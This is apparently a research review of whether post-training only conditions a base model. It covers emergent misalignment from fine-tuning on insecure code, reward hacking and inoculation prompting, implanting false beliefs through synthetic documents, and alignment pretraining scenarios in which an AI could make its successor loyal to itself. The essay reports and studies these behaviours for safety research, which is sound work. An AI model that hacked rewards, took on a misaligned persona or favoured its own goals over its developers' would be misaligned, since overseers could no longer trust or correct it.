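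Lowering the temperature differs from sharpening whole answers because it sharpens each token separately and ignores what may come later. Suppose, in a variation on Karan and Du's example, that a model can give four answers. One starts with the word "a" and has a probability of 0.4, and three start with "b" and have 0.2 each. With α = 2, sharpening whole answers gives "a" a weight of 0.16 and "b" a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the sampler starts with "a" 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature by the same factor squares the first word's probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, so the sampler starts with "a" only 31% of the time, even though the most probable answer starts with "a".

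Nobody can compute the sum over all responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in everything written so far, and the model rewrites the text from there to the end of the block.
3. The program accepts the new version with probability min{1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old | new)/q(new | old)}, where q is the chance that the rewriting step would turn one version into the other. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
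4. After ten such attempts the model writes the next block, and the cycle repeats.

No step checks whether an answer is right. The method uses about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for responses of average length on the maths test.

Karan and Du compared their sampler with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to determine the reward. The reinforcement learning used only maths problems. The tests were 500 competition maths problems, 164 programming tasks and 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, and the scores are percentages correct.

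| Base model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Maths | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | Programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | Science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | Programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | Science | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

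Sharpened sampling recovered about 86% of the gain from reinforcement learning on maths, and it did better than the trained models on programming. But low temperature alone accounts for more than half of the maths gain. Sampling outperformed training by the widest margin on the study's third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which isn't a base model and which training had made worse at programming.

Later tests were less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same sampler on newer models with ordinary sampling at a temperature already lowered to 0.6. On the 500 maths problems, the sampler raised Qwen3 4B's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On recent problems from the AIME, a much harder American contest, the sampler gave no consistent gain over greedy decoding, and the share of responses with no final answer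 rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small instruction-tuned models, either towards a sharpened version of themselves or towards correct answers, and found that sharpening gave limited gains. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster way to sample from the same distribution as the original sampler. It runs 7 to 40 times faster and matches or exceeds the original's scores in 13 of 16 comparisons.

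Sharpened sampling therefore elicits more from a base model than ordinary sampling does, but on hard problems it doesn't replace training. It also suits the conditioning route poorly, because it produces unusually probable text rather than text a typical author would write. The most probable solution to a research problem may be the most conventional one.

### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

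If reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that the base model lacks, no prompt will elicit them from the base model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail at k = 1, but in 256 attempts it has a 92% chance of at least one success. Large values of k therefore show which problems a model can solve, even if it rarely does.

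They compared base and trained versions of Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on maths. They made similar comparisons for programming and visual reasoning, starting from models that already had some tuning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems, sometimes by nearly 30 percentage points. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On one set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems when given 128 attempts at each. In one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

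A base model might reach right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rare successes. Of 25 school maths problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The trained model's responses were also probable under the base model, though this check covered only two problems. They concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the whole curve.

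The replies accept the curves but dispute the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems and finds that some the base model failed in all 256 attempts become solvable during training. The totals don't show this because the model stops solving an even larger number of other problems. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

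Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that ordinary training struggles with such problems because it rewards each attempt relative to the average of its group. When every attempt fails, they all score the same as the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues instead find problems at the edge of a model's ability, show it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resume reinforcement learning, repeating the process for three rounds in all. Pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The new ability may well have come from the teacher, which would be consistent with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

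Two other studies suggest when training can teach a model something new. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model that already had the component skills learned to combine them through training, and that the starting model did not match the trained one in 512 attempts. When the starting model had memorised the combined task, it matched the trained model within 32 attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a sufficiently detailed and correct reward can teach behaviour that has negligible probability in the base model. Most of the experiments above rewarded only the final answer, which is a much weaker signal.

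All of this depends on treating what a model achieves in a large number of attempts (k) as the limit of what it can do, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions that this is an imperfect proxy. A language model gives some probability to every text, so with enough attempts it would produce any proof. The practical question is how rare the behaviour is and whether a prompt can make it common.

Zhang and colleagues have the most direct evidence on that last point. They combined Qwen3 4B with its trained version on 120 AIME problems, using the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the mixture scored 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained model alone. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, the trained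 model 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The mixture's lead over the base model could be due to chance.

The trained model almost always began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, is the simplest form of conditioning. It raised the base model's score to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain from training, although that model's score varied by about two points between runs. The remaining gain did not reduce to a prompt or a rule. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Inserting "Wait" at set places, to imitate the trained model's habit of stopping to check itself, lowered the score to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from putting the right words in the right places, including many words unrelated to checking. They suggest that training may also improve a model's ability to detect when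 its reasoning has gone wrong, but they did not test this.

### What the conditioning hypothesis predicts

The fine-tuning-as-conditioning hypothesis can seem to explain everything, because in a loose sense any post-trained model is a conditional of its base model. Call the base model's probability for a text p(x) and the post-trained model's q(x), and let M be the largest value of q(x)/p(x) over texts of some limited length. Draw texts from the base model and keep each one with probability

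q(x) / (M × p(x))

The texts that remain follow q exactly, so q is p conditional on the text having been kept. The construction works for sharpened sampling, for reinforcement learning and for a model trained on gibberish. It shows only that conditioning on some event would turn p into q, and that event may be extremely improbable, since on average only one in M of the base model's texts is kept.

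The hypothesis makes definite predictions only if the event is of a certain kind, such as "the author is a patient, well-informed assistant". In that case, traits that go together in human authors should change together, even when the training data show only one of them. A short description or a few examples of the right author should have roughly the same effect as fine-tuning, as they partly did in the URIAL experiments. Because the other authors remain in the model, a modest amount of further training or a different context should bring them back.

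Behaviour that no prompt elicits, and that belongs to no author the base model could predict, would count against the hypothesis. One example would be a skill that reinforcement learning built from almost nothing. Another would be an aim that persisted whichever character the model was playing. Detecting such an aim requires the tests for goal pursuit described in a later section. It would also count against the hypothesis if narrow training data clearly implied something about the author's character, but training on it changed only the narrow behaviour it targeted.

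### Narrow training, broad effects

The best-known evidence for the prediction about traits comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Nothing in the data concerned ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AIs. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave practically none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

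In one control experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear, so it depended on what the exchange implied about the person writing the code. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes one for a lesson is probably a teacher. A predictor that infers what kind of person wrote a text should generalise in this way. In another experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and it then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

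In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the network by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into a large set of features, many of which people can interpret. Several features that became more active resembled characters. The one with the strongest control over misalignment was a "toxic persona" feature, which responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Its activity helped predict which models would become misaligned. A few hundred examples of harmless behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model, as one would expect if the earlier character had remained available.

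Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic draw such results together in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, a person talking to an AI assistant is interacting with something like a character in a story the model is writing. This is a weaker claim than the fine-tuning-as-conditioning hypothesis, under which post-training only selects a character and does not refine it. They leave open how complete their account is, including whether a model could contain sources of agency outside the Assistant.

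These findings support selection among characters, and I know of no simpler account of the security-class control, but they do not show that selection is all that happened. The experiments measured the model's answers to a set of questions, so they could have missed something new that the model acquired while also switching character. A sparse autoencoder could likewise miss a component that fine-tuning built from scratch, because it recovers features that were common in the activations on which the researchers fitted it. The fine-tuned GPT-4o also still gave acceptable answers to most questions, so fine-tuning had changed the odds among characters more than it had settled on one. That makes it hard to say what a clean selection would look like.

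### Models trained with far more reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence in this section concerns light or moderate post-training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, and Zhang and colleagues stopped their reinforcement learning after 460 steps on a single maths dataset. Developers of the leading 2026 models use much more reinforcement learning, on long tasks where the model uses tools and is rewarded for results.

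Hubinger and colleagues argue that a base model remains a predictor partly because pre-training is short-sighted and gives the network little reason to understand its own place in the world. They argue that reinforcement learning removes both protections, because a model that acts can earn more reward by understanding its own situation, and the training can reward plans whose benefits come much later. A base model already needs some machinery for long-term planning to predict people, who make plans, and they worry that reinforcement learning could lead the model to use that machinery for its own planning.

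The evidence on abilities already casts some doubt on the hypothesis. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, classifies about two thirds of the maths and programming studies it covers as mainly improving the first attempt, and about one third as reporting success on a wider range of problems. It associates the wider gains with training that deliberately manages exploration. Yue and colleagues suggest that continued scaling and interaction with an environment over many turns might produce the wider gains they did not find.

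The evidence on character probably carries over better. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, so the effect doesn't depend on imitating written examples. This is still far from showing that heavy training on tasks only selects a character, because perhaps no author in the training text wrote a successful plan for operating software over thousands of steps.

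Outside researchers can't settle this for the leading closed models, because the comparison needs the base model, which developers rarely share. Zhao and colleagues got access to the base version of GPT-4 through an OpenAI research programme, but the post-trained model they compared it with dates from March 2023, before training of this kind became common.

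## Labelling training text by its source

Three example dialogues, or sometimes a single opening word, can change what a base model writes. Developers could also label every training document with its source. In the conditioning route, a user who wants text like that of a careful journal could then put the journal's label at the top of the prompt. Scientist AI needs the labels so that its Predictor can learn from human writing without adopting the claims and motives in it.

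### From a sentence to a record

Bengio and colleagues illustrate contextualization with the sentence "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²" from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ. An ordinary language model trained on the page learns to produce this sentence in similar contexts. Contextualization would process the sentence in four steps.

1. The labelling program checks whether the sentence is a direct measurement, the confirmed output of a program or a proven statement. It is none of these, so it becomes a communication act.
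2. The program writes a record stating that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made this claim in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false, because the FAQ does contain the words.
3. The claim, without its source, becomes a separate statement in factual syntax whose truth nobody has observed. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the unobserved statements that might account for the record.
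4. The Predictor gives the statement a probability, and training adjusts this to fit the rest of the dataset. Bengio and colleagues expect the probability to end up negligible, because the claim conflicts with most of the other data.

The source recorded in the second step matters in the fourth. The Flat Earth Society would publish its claim whether or not the Earth were accelerating, so the record is about equally likely in both cases and, by Bayes' rule, barely changes the probability that the claim is true. A claim from an observatory that rarely publishes errors should change the probability much more. The labels don't include a reliability score, so the Predictor has to learn from the data how far to trust each source.

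Other kinds of text need different treatment, as these cases from Bengio and colleagues show.

| Raw text | Record in the dataset | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The Flat Earth claim | The FAQ stated the claim in 2025 | Whether the claim is true |
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Nothing, since a greeting is neither true nor false |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said that red is the best color | Nothing about the world, since the sentence expresses a preference |
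| The confirmed output of a program | The output, in factual syntax | Nothing |

The boundary between the two classes is less clear than it appears in the table. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero gives the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are conclusions that scientists drew from a great deal of evidence, rather than single measurements or theorems, and elsewhere Bengio and colleagues say that scientific theories should enter the dataset as communication acts. They allow the designers of the labelling program to treat some scientific statements as facts. The Predictor treats everything recorded as a fact as certain, so if the designers record a false theory as a fact, no amount of contrary evidence in the same dataset can lower its probability. To limit the damage from labelling errors, Bengio and colleagues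 suggest quality checks and more frequent abstention.

Removing the source in the third step can also remove part of the meaning. In general relativity, the ground accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s² relative to a freely falling object, so a physicist could correctly write the same sentence as the FAQ. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to treat such ambiguity as uncertainty rather than settle confidently on one reading.

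### Labels as handles

The simplest label is a web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and others put each document's URL in front of it during pre-training, then removed the URLs near the end so that the model would also work without them. This method, MeCo, sped up pre-training by as much as 33%. After training, conditioning the model on a source by adding a suitable URL to the prompt could further improve its performance and reduce harmful output. Gao and others did not study how post-training affects the labels, and they don't know why the labels help.

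The benefit seems to depend on how specific the labels are. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model trained with fine-grained labels needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels, while coarse labels gave no noticeable speed-up. One of the fine-grained labels was a score for the document's quality. Giving the model both this score and the URL made it learn faster at first, but it ended up about level with a model trained without labels.

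Scientist AI's distinction between facts and communication acts is very coarse, with only two values. If the pattern carries over, most of any gain in training speed would come from labelling the source, venue and date. But these experiments measured general performance, and a model could learn faster from labels without getting better at discounting claims from unreliable sources.

Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested models on artificial languages generated by formal grammars, so the hidden properties of every text were known. Given a short prompt, models trained with labels were worse at inferring these properties than models trained without them. They caught up when given a longer prompt, and they did better on tasks that depended on the properties.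 In the conditioning route, a user often gives the model a short opening and relies on it to work out who might have written it, so a model trained on labelled text may need the label in the prompt too.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, on a different kind of label: a tag whose contents the model was supposed to accept as true. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas. For each fact, a language model wrote documents that took it for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and Sutradhar and Roger kept 200 to 500 of them. Each training example put one fact inside the tag, followed by one of its documents. Some examples used true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

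Sutradhar and Roger then put false facts that the model had never seen into the tag and asked questions about them. They measured how often the model acted on a fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The model had therefore learned what the tag meant as well as the individual claims it was trained on.

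They also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that estimates which words an internal state points towards. When the original model processed a false fact, the tool returned words such as "false" and "wrong" more often than usual. In the trained model, the results for a false fact in the tag were much like those for a true one. The belief was still weaker than one implanted by training on a single fact, and the model backed down more often when users challenged its answers.

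For the conditioning route, this is encouraging evidence that training can turn a label into a means of control that works on new content. Scientist AI needs nearly the opposite from its source labels. When the original Qwen model answered in line with a tagged fact, its answer almost always included the fact's source. Sutradhar and Roger counted that as a failure and trained the model to stop, but contextualization depends on preserving this kind of attribution. The tag is closer to factual syntax, since both mark statements to be taken as true. The experiment suggests that a model can learn to follow such a notation, and that it will also treat a tagged falsehood as true.

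### Training on a claim without believing it

A communication-act label has to let a model train on a claim without coming to believe it. The closest tests of this use synthetic document fine-tuning, the method Sutradhar and Roger adapted. Researchers train a model on many machine-written documents written as if a false claim were true, then check whether the model believes it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), one at a time. Each training run used 40,000 synthetic documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One plausible falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). An absurd one was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For most of the plausible falsehoods, the model used the false fact in related tasks and defended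 it when arguing with another AI. Absurd beliefs were more fragile, and the model could often identify them as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted them.

Slocum and colleagues then had an AI model rewrite the documents to cite well-known institutions, believable invented ones, or none. These changes did not affect how far the trained model accepted the claims. This result seems to conflict with earlier work by Krasheninnikov and others, which Slocum and colleagues cite as suggesting that models learn to trust reliable-looking documents more. The model may have learned the claim so thoroughly from 40,000 documents repeating it that the sources no longer mattered.

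Explicit warnings did little better. In another version, every document began with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. Some versions also named the false parts. These warnings weakened belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues got the same result with a prefix describing the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the model noticed the disclaimer and recognised that they were false, but this did not stop it from learning the claim.

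This is a serious problem for the idea that labels alone stop a model from believing claims in its training text. Next-token prediction may explain why this happens. To predict the next word in a document about baking at 450°F, a model has to learn that such documents give this temperature. It could store that as a fact about the documents or as a fact about cakes, and the training penalty doesn't distinguish between them. A warning at the top doesn't change this, because the rest of the document still asserts the claim.

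Contextualization would attribute each claim to its source, whereas these disclaimers only warned about the document as a whole. It would also do this from the start of training, so that the Predictor could learn how claims from different sources relate to measurements and proofs. Llama saw the warnings only after pre-training on ordinary text. The experiments show that late, occasional labels have a weak effect, but they didn't test consistent labelling from the start, which could work differently.

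One kind of instruction did keep the claims out. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began with a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's first message. The prompt listed the false facts, said they were false and told the model to pretend otherwise. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer held the implanted beliefs. They think the instruction confined the learning to a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary answers unchanged. A similar instruction at the top of documents, where no assistant was speaking, weakened the beliefs but did not prevent them.

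### Inoculation prompting

Researchers have used the same effect to limit the spread of bad behaviour. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, then leave it out when the model is in use. The classroom version of the insecure-code experiment worked in a similar way, because the user's request gave the model an innocent reason for writing the code.

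*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and colleagues, applied the method to the insecure-code data, using a system prompt during training that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. When tested with no system prompt, or with one describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model did not show the broad misalignment that such training usually causes. If the training prompt already describes an assistant that would write insecure code, the model can learn to fit the examples with little change to its usual character.

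The method also works with reinforcement learning, according to *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post that quotes the original research. The researchers studied reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Changing one line of the system prompt to make reward hacking acceptable reduced the model's final misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though it still hacked in over 99% of cases. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its pre-training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the new line broke this association.

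Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), explain the effect by how much the model has left to learn. Suppose training rewards a behaviour until it appears all the time. If a model shows the behaviour 5% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it, training has to raise the rate by 95 points without the instruction but only 10 points with it, so training with the instruction changes the model less. If this explanation is right, the best instructions should be the ones that already elicit the behaviour most strongly, and Wichers and colleagues found that pattern. Developers can therefore compare many candidate instructions before training.

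A strong instruction is sometimes hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit bad advice or broad misalignment often failed, perhaps because the starting models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". Refusal should be less of an obstacle in a base model, which has not been trained to refuse.

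Inoculation confines the behaviour to certain contexts but does not remove it. Tan and colleagues found that telling the inoculated model "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. The prompts "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also brought some of it back, though neither mentions malice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for inoculation and two other remedies, one of which mixed the bad examples with other data. Models could show no misalignment on standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues from the bad examples. The remedies reduced misbehaviour even when the cues were present. The experiments were small and artificial.

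This is roughly how a source label should work for the conditioning route, since the model can still write like a villain but does so only when the context calls for one. Scientist AI also needs a Predictor that can predict villains. But the boundary around those contexts is imprecise, which is a worry for both routes. If a request for secure code can bring out behaviour that training attached to an evil assistant, a label on one kind of source may affect predictions about others.

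### Text about AI systems

Labels could matter most for text about AI. The internet contains many stories and warnings about AIs that deceive people or resist shutdown, and a model that learns what AIs are like from this text may behave the same way when it plays an AI assistant.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. Korbak and others had already built human preferences into pre-training in 2023, but Tice and colleagues changed only the text about AI. One version used ordinary web text, and another left out most of the text about AI. Two more added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AIs faced difficult choices. The AIs chose badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

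The researchers then used a prompt that cast the models as an AI assistant and asked them to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second.

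| Training text | Questions matched by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, which had no effect on the second group of questions. The effect of the good examples survived post-training. With a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the post-trained model from the last row chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only during the final stage of base-model training gave most of the benefit. These results come from small models answering short multiple-choice questions, and the cost of training prevented Tice and colleagues from repeating the runs to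 measure chance variation. They also found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect on actions in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They further trained pre-trained models on synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. One set described Claude, Anthropic's assistant, as often cheating for reward, and the other described it as never doing so. In their XL model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. The first set did not increase hacking in the L model. Realistic post-training removed the most harmful changes and left the others much weaker.

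A further experiment suggests that post-training can hide the influence of such documents without erasing it. Hu and colleagues trained models on the documents and then on examples of helpful answers, after which the models reasoned very little about how to maximise reward. They then trained the models in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. The models trained on documents about a cheating Claude started reasoning about reward much more often than the others. The researchers describe all this work as preliminary, and they used a large amount of synthetic text, roughly 92 million tokens in one set and 150 million in the other.

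LawZero cites an Anthropic finding of this kind as a reason to contextualize. It argues that if the training data records stories about misbehaving AIs as things that people wrote, the Predictor has no incentive to imitate the behaviour in them. Nobody has tested this argument, which combines two separate effects. Text about AIs first changes what a model predicts an AI will do. Those predictions shape the model's own behaviour only when someone casts it as an AI assistant, as Tice and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both did.

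Labels could weaken the first effect. A careful reader gives a science fiction film little weight as evidence about real AIs, and a Predictor that knew the source could do the same. The experiments on disclaimers suggest an ordinary language model might not do so. Truthful reports of AIs misbehaving are good evidence, so they should also raise the Predictor's estimate of how often AIs misbehave.

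Scientist AI is meant to avoid the second effect by never training the Predictor to act as an assistant. If this works, the Predictor could predict that AIs will behave badly without behaving badly itself, but the protection would come from its training target, not from the labels. The effect could return if software used the Predictor to predict what an AI agent would do next and then took that action.

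The results from Tice and colleagues also indicate how much labels could achieve on an ordinary language model. Perfect labels would stop stories about bad AIs from influencing the assistant, much as removing the stories would. Removing AI-related text lowered the misaligned rate from 45% to 31%, far less than adding good examples did. The comparison is rough, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable text. Tice and colleagues suggest combining good examples with some filtering and rewritten versions of existing text about misalignment. They left to future work the question of whether something like inoculation could work during pre-training.

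### Labels without a truth variable

In all of these experiments, the label is extra text that a model can use when it predicts words or chooses actions. Scientist AI adds a latent truth variable for every claim, which next-token prediction does not have, and this could change the outcome. Suppose the dataset contains 40,000 guides recommending 450°F for cakes. Contextualization would turn them into records of what each guide stated, and the model would be trained to assign the claim itself the probability that best accounts for both those records and all the ordinary recipes that give 350°F. If the guides seem to come from a single author who is making things up, they should count as little more than one unreliable source.

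Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the proper meaning of the truth variable partly because the same words express a claim in a record and a hypothesis in factual syntax. A single representation of "cakes bake at 450°F" is the most efficient way to handle both, and the truth of a claim often explains why many people in different places assert it. But if the network strengthens its representation of a claim every time the claim appears in a record, the shared words could also make the claim's probability rise with repetition, much as belief did in Llama despite the warnings. Bengio and colleagues present their view as an assumption and have not tested it.

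No published experiment described here combines labels across a whole corpus with a truth variable. MeCo comes closest on the first point because it labelled an entire pre-training corpus, but its labels were web addresses and its model predicted only text. Tice and colleagues' work gives some idea of the scale such an experiment would need. Each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Their synthetic documents totalled about 11 billion tokens, and labelling the whole training corpus would mean processing about fifty times as much text.

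## Asking a model what is true rather than what people say

Contextualization would give the Predictor records of who said what, plus an unobserved variable for whether each claim is true. A user could then ask whether someone made a claim or whether the claim is true. The two answers can differ widely even when the Predictor makes no mistakes, as a small calculation shows.

### One claim, two probabilities

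Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a claim X has a prior probability of 0.3. Each source that writes about the subject does so without looking at what other sources wrote, and asserts X with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.6 if it is false. An assertion is therefore 1.5 times as likely if X is true, which makes it weak evidence for X.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that X is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Each independent assertion multiplies the odds by 1.5, so three assertions raise them to about 1.45. The probability of X is then 1.45 / 2.45, or about 0.59.

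A fourth source may be writing in a world where X is true or in one where it is false, so the chance that it asserts X is an average over the two:

P(fourth source asserts X) = 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.6 × 0.41 = 0.78

Now someone measures X directly, with an instrument that is wrong 5% of the time, and the result is that X is false. This result has probability 0.05 if X is true and 0.95 if X is false, so the odds of X fall from 1.45 to 1.45 × 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.076, and the probability of X falls to 0.07. If the fourth source hasn't heard about the measurement, it still asserts X with probability 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.6 × 0.93, or 0.62.

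| Evidence so far | Odds of X | Probability that X is true | Probability that the next source asserts X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| One assertion | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Two assertions | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Three assertions | 1.45 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Three assertions and a measurement against X | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.62 |

In the last row, X is almost certainly false, but the next source will probably assert it anyway. The figures in the right-hand column stay between 0.6 and 0.9 whatever the evidence, because careless sources repeat X even when it is false. A perfect text predictor would give these figures. They are the correct probabilities for what people will write, but they would mislead anyone who took them as the chance that X is true.

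If the second and third sources copied the first, both columns change. Their assertions add no evidence, so the probability of X stays at 0.39. An independent fourth source would then assert X with probability 0.72, and another copier would assert it with probability 1. After the measurement, the probability of X would fall to 0.03, but the copier would still assert it.

A reader often can't tell whether sources copied one another. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the second and third sources copied the first. Three matching assertions have a probability of 0.69 if two are copies and 0.37 if all are independent, so the agreement raises the probability of copying to 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.37), or 0.65. The probability of X is then 0.65 × 0.39 + 0.35 × 0.59, or 0.46. Treating all three assertions as independent would give 0.59.

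The example assumed agreement on which hidden state is called "true", but the assertions alone don't settle this. A second model could have a hidden variable Z with a prior of 0.7, where sources assert X with probability 0.6 when Z holds and 0.9 when it doesn't. This is the first model with the two states renamed. It predicts every assertion equally well, but after three of them it gives Z a probability of 0.41. A network that attached the words "X is true" to Z would fit everything people said but call X true in the state where it is false. Other evidence about X, such as the measurement, is needed to rule that out.

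### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a general form of this difficulty in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A capable model may have worked out something that its output doesn't reveal, and the problem is how to make it report this when nobody can check the answer.

The obvious method is to train the model on questions that people can answer and hope that it keeps answering truthfully when the questions get harder. But this training rewards reporting what a well-informed person would believe as much as reporting what is true. The two policies give the same answers wherever the trainers are right, which is the whole training set if they have labelled it correctly. They differ only on questions where people are wrong or have no idea, which is where the model would be most useful.

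In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) says that people can query a statistical model about the variables for which it had examples. If the causes they care about never appear in the data, people may have no way to ask about those causes, even though the model relies on them to make its predictions.

The conditioning route mostly avoids the problem, because its user asks only for text and hopes that the predicted author is honest and well informed.

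### The partial answer in Scientist AI

Scientist AI tries to name the hidden causes in ordinary language. For every record that someone asserted X, the Explainer must consider "X is true" as a possible cause, so people can ask the Predictor about X in the same words. Bengio says in his talk that a query in the form "somebody would say X" should return roughly what a base model would, while a query in factual syntax should return the Predictor's estimate of whether X is true. If this works, one of the Predictor's two modes is the conditioning route.

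One objection is that factual syntax would be rare in the training data, because nearly everything people write outside mathematics and the measured sciences would become a communication act. The Predictor might then never learn to use factual syntax for history or politics. Bengio and colleagues reply that the hidden variable gives the Predictor this practice, because it must judge whether each assertion about a treaty or a motive is true.

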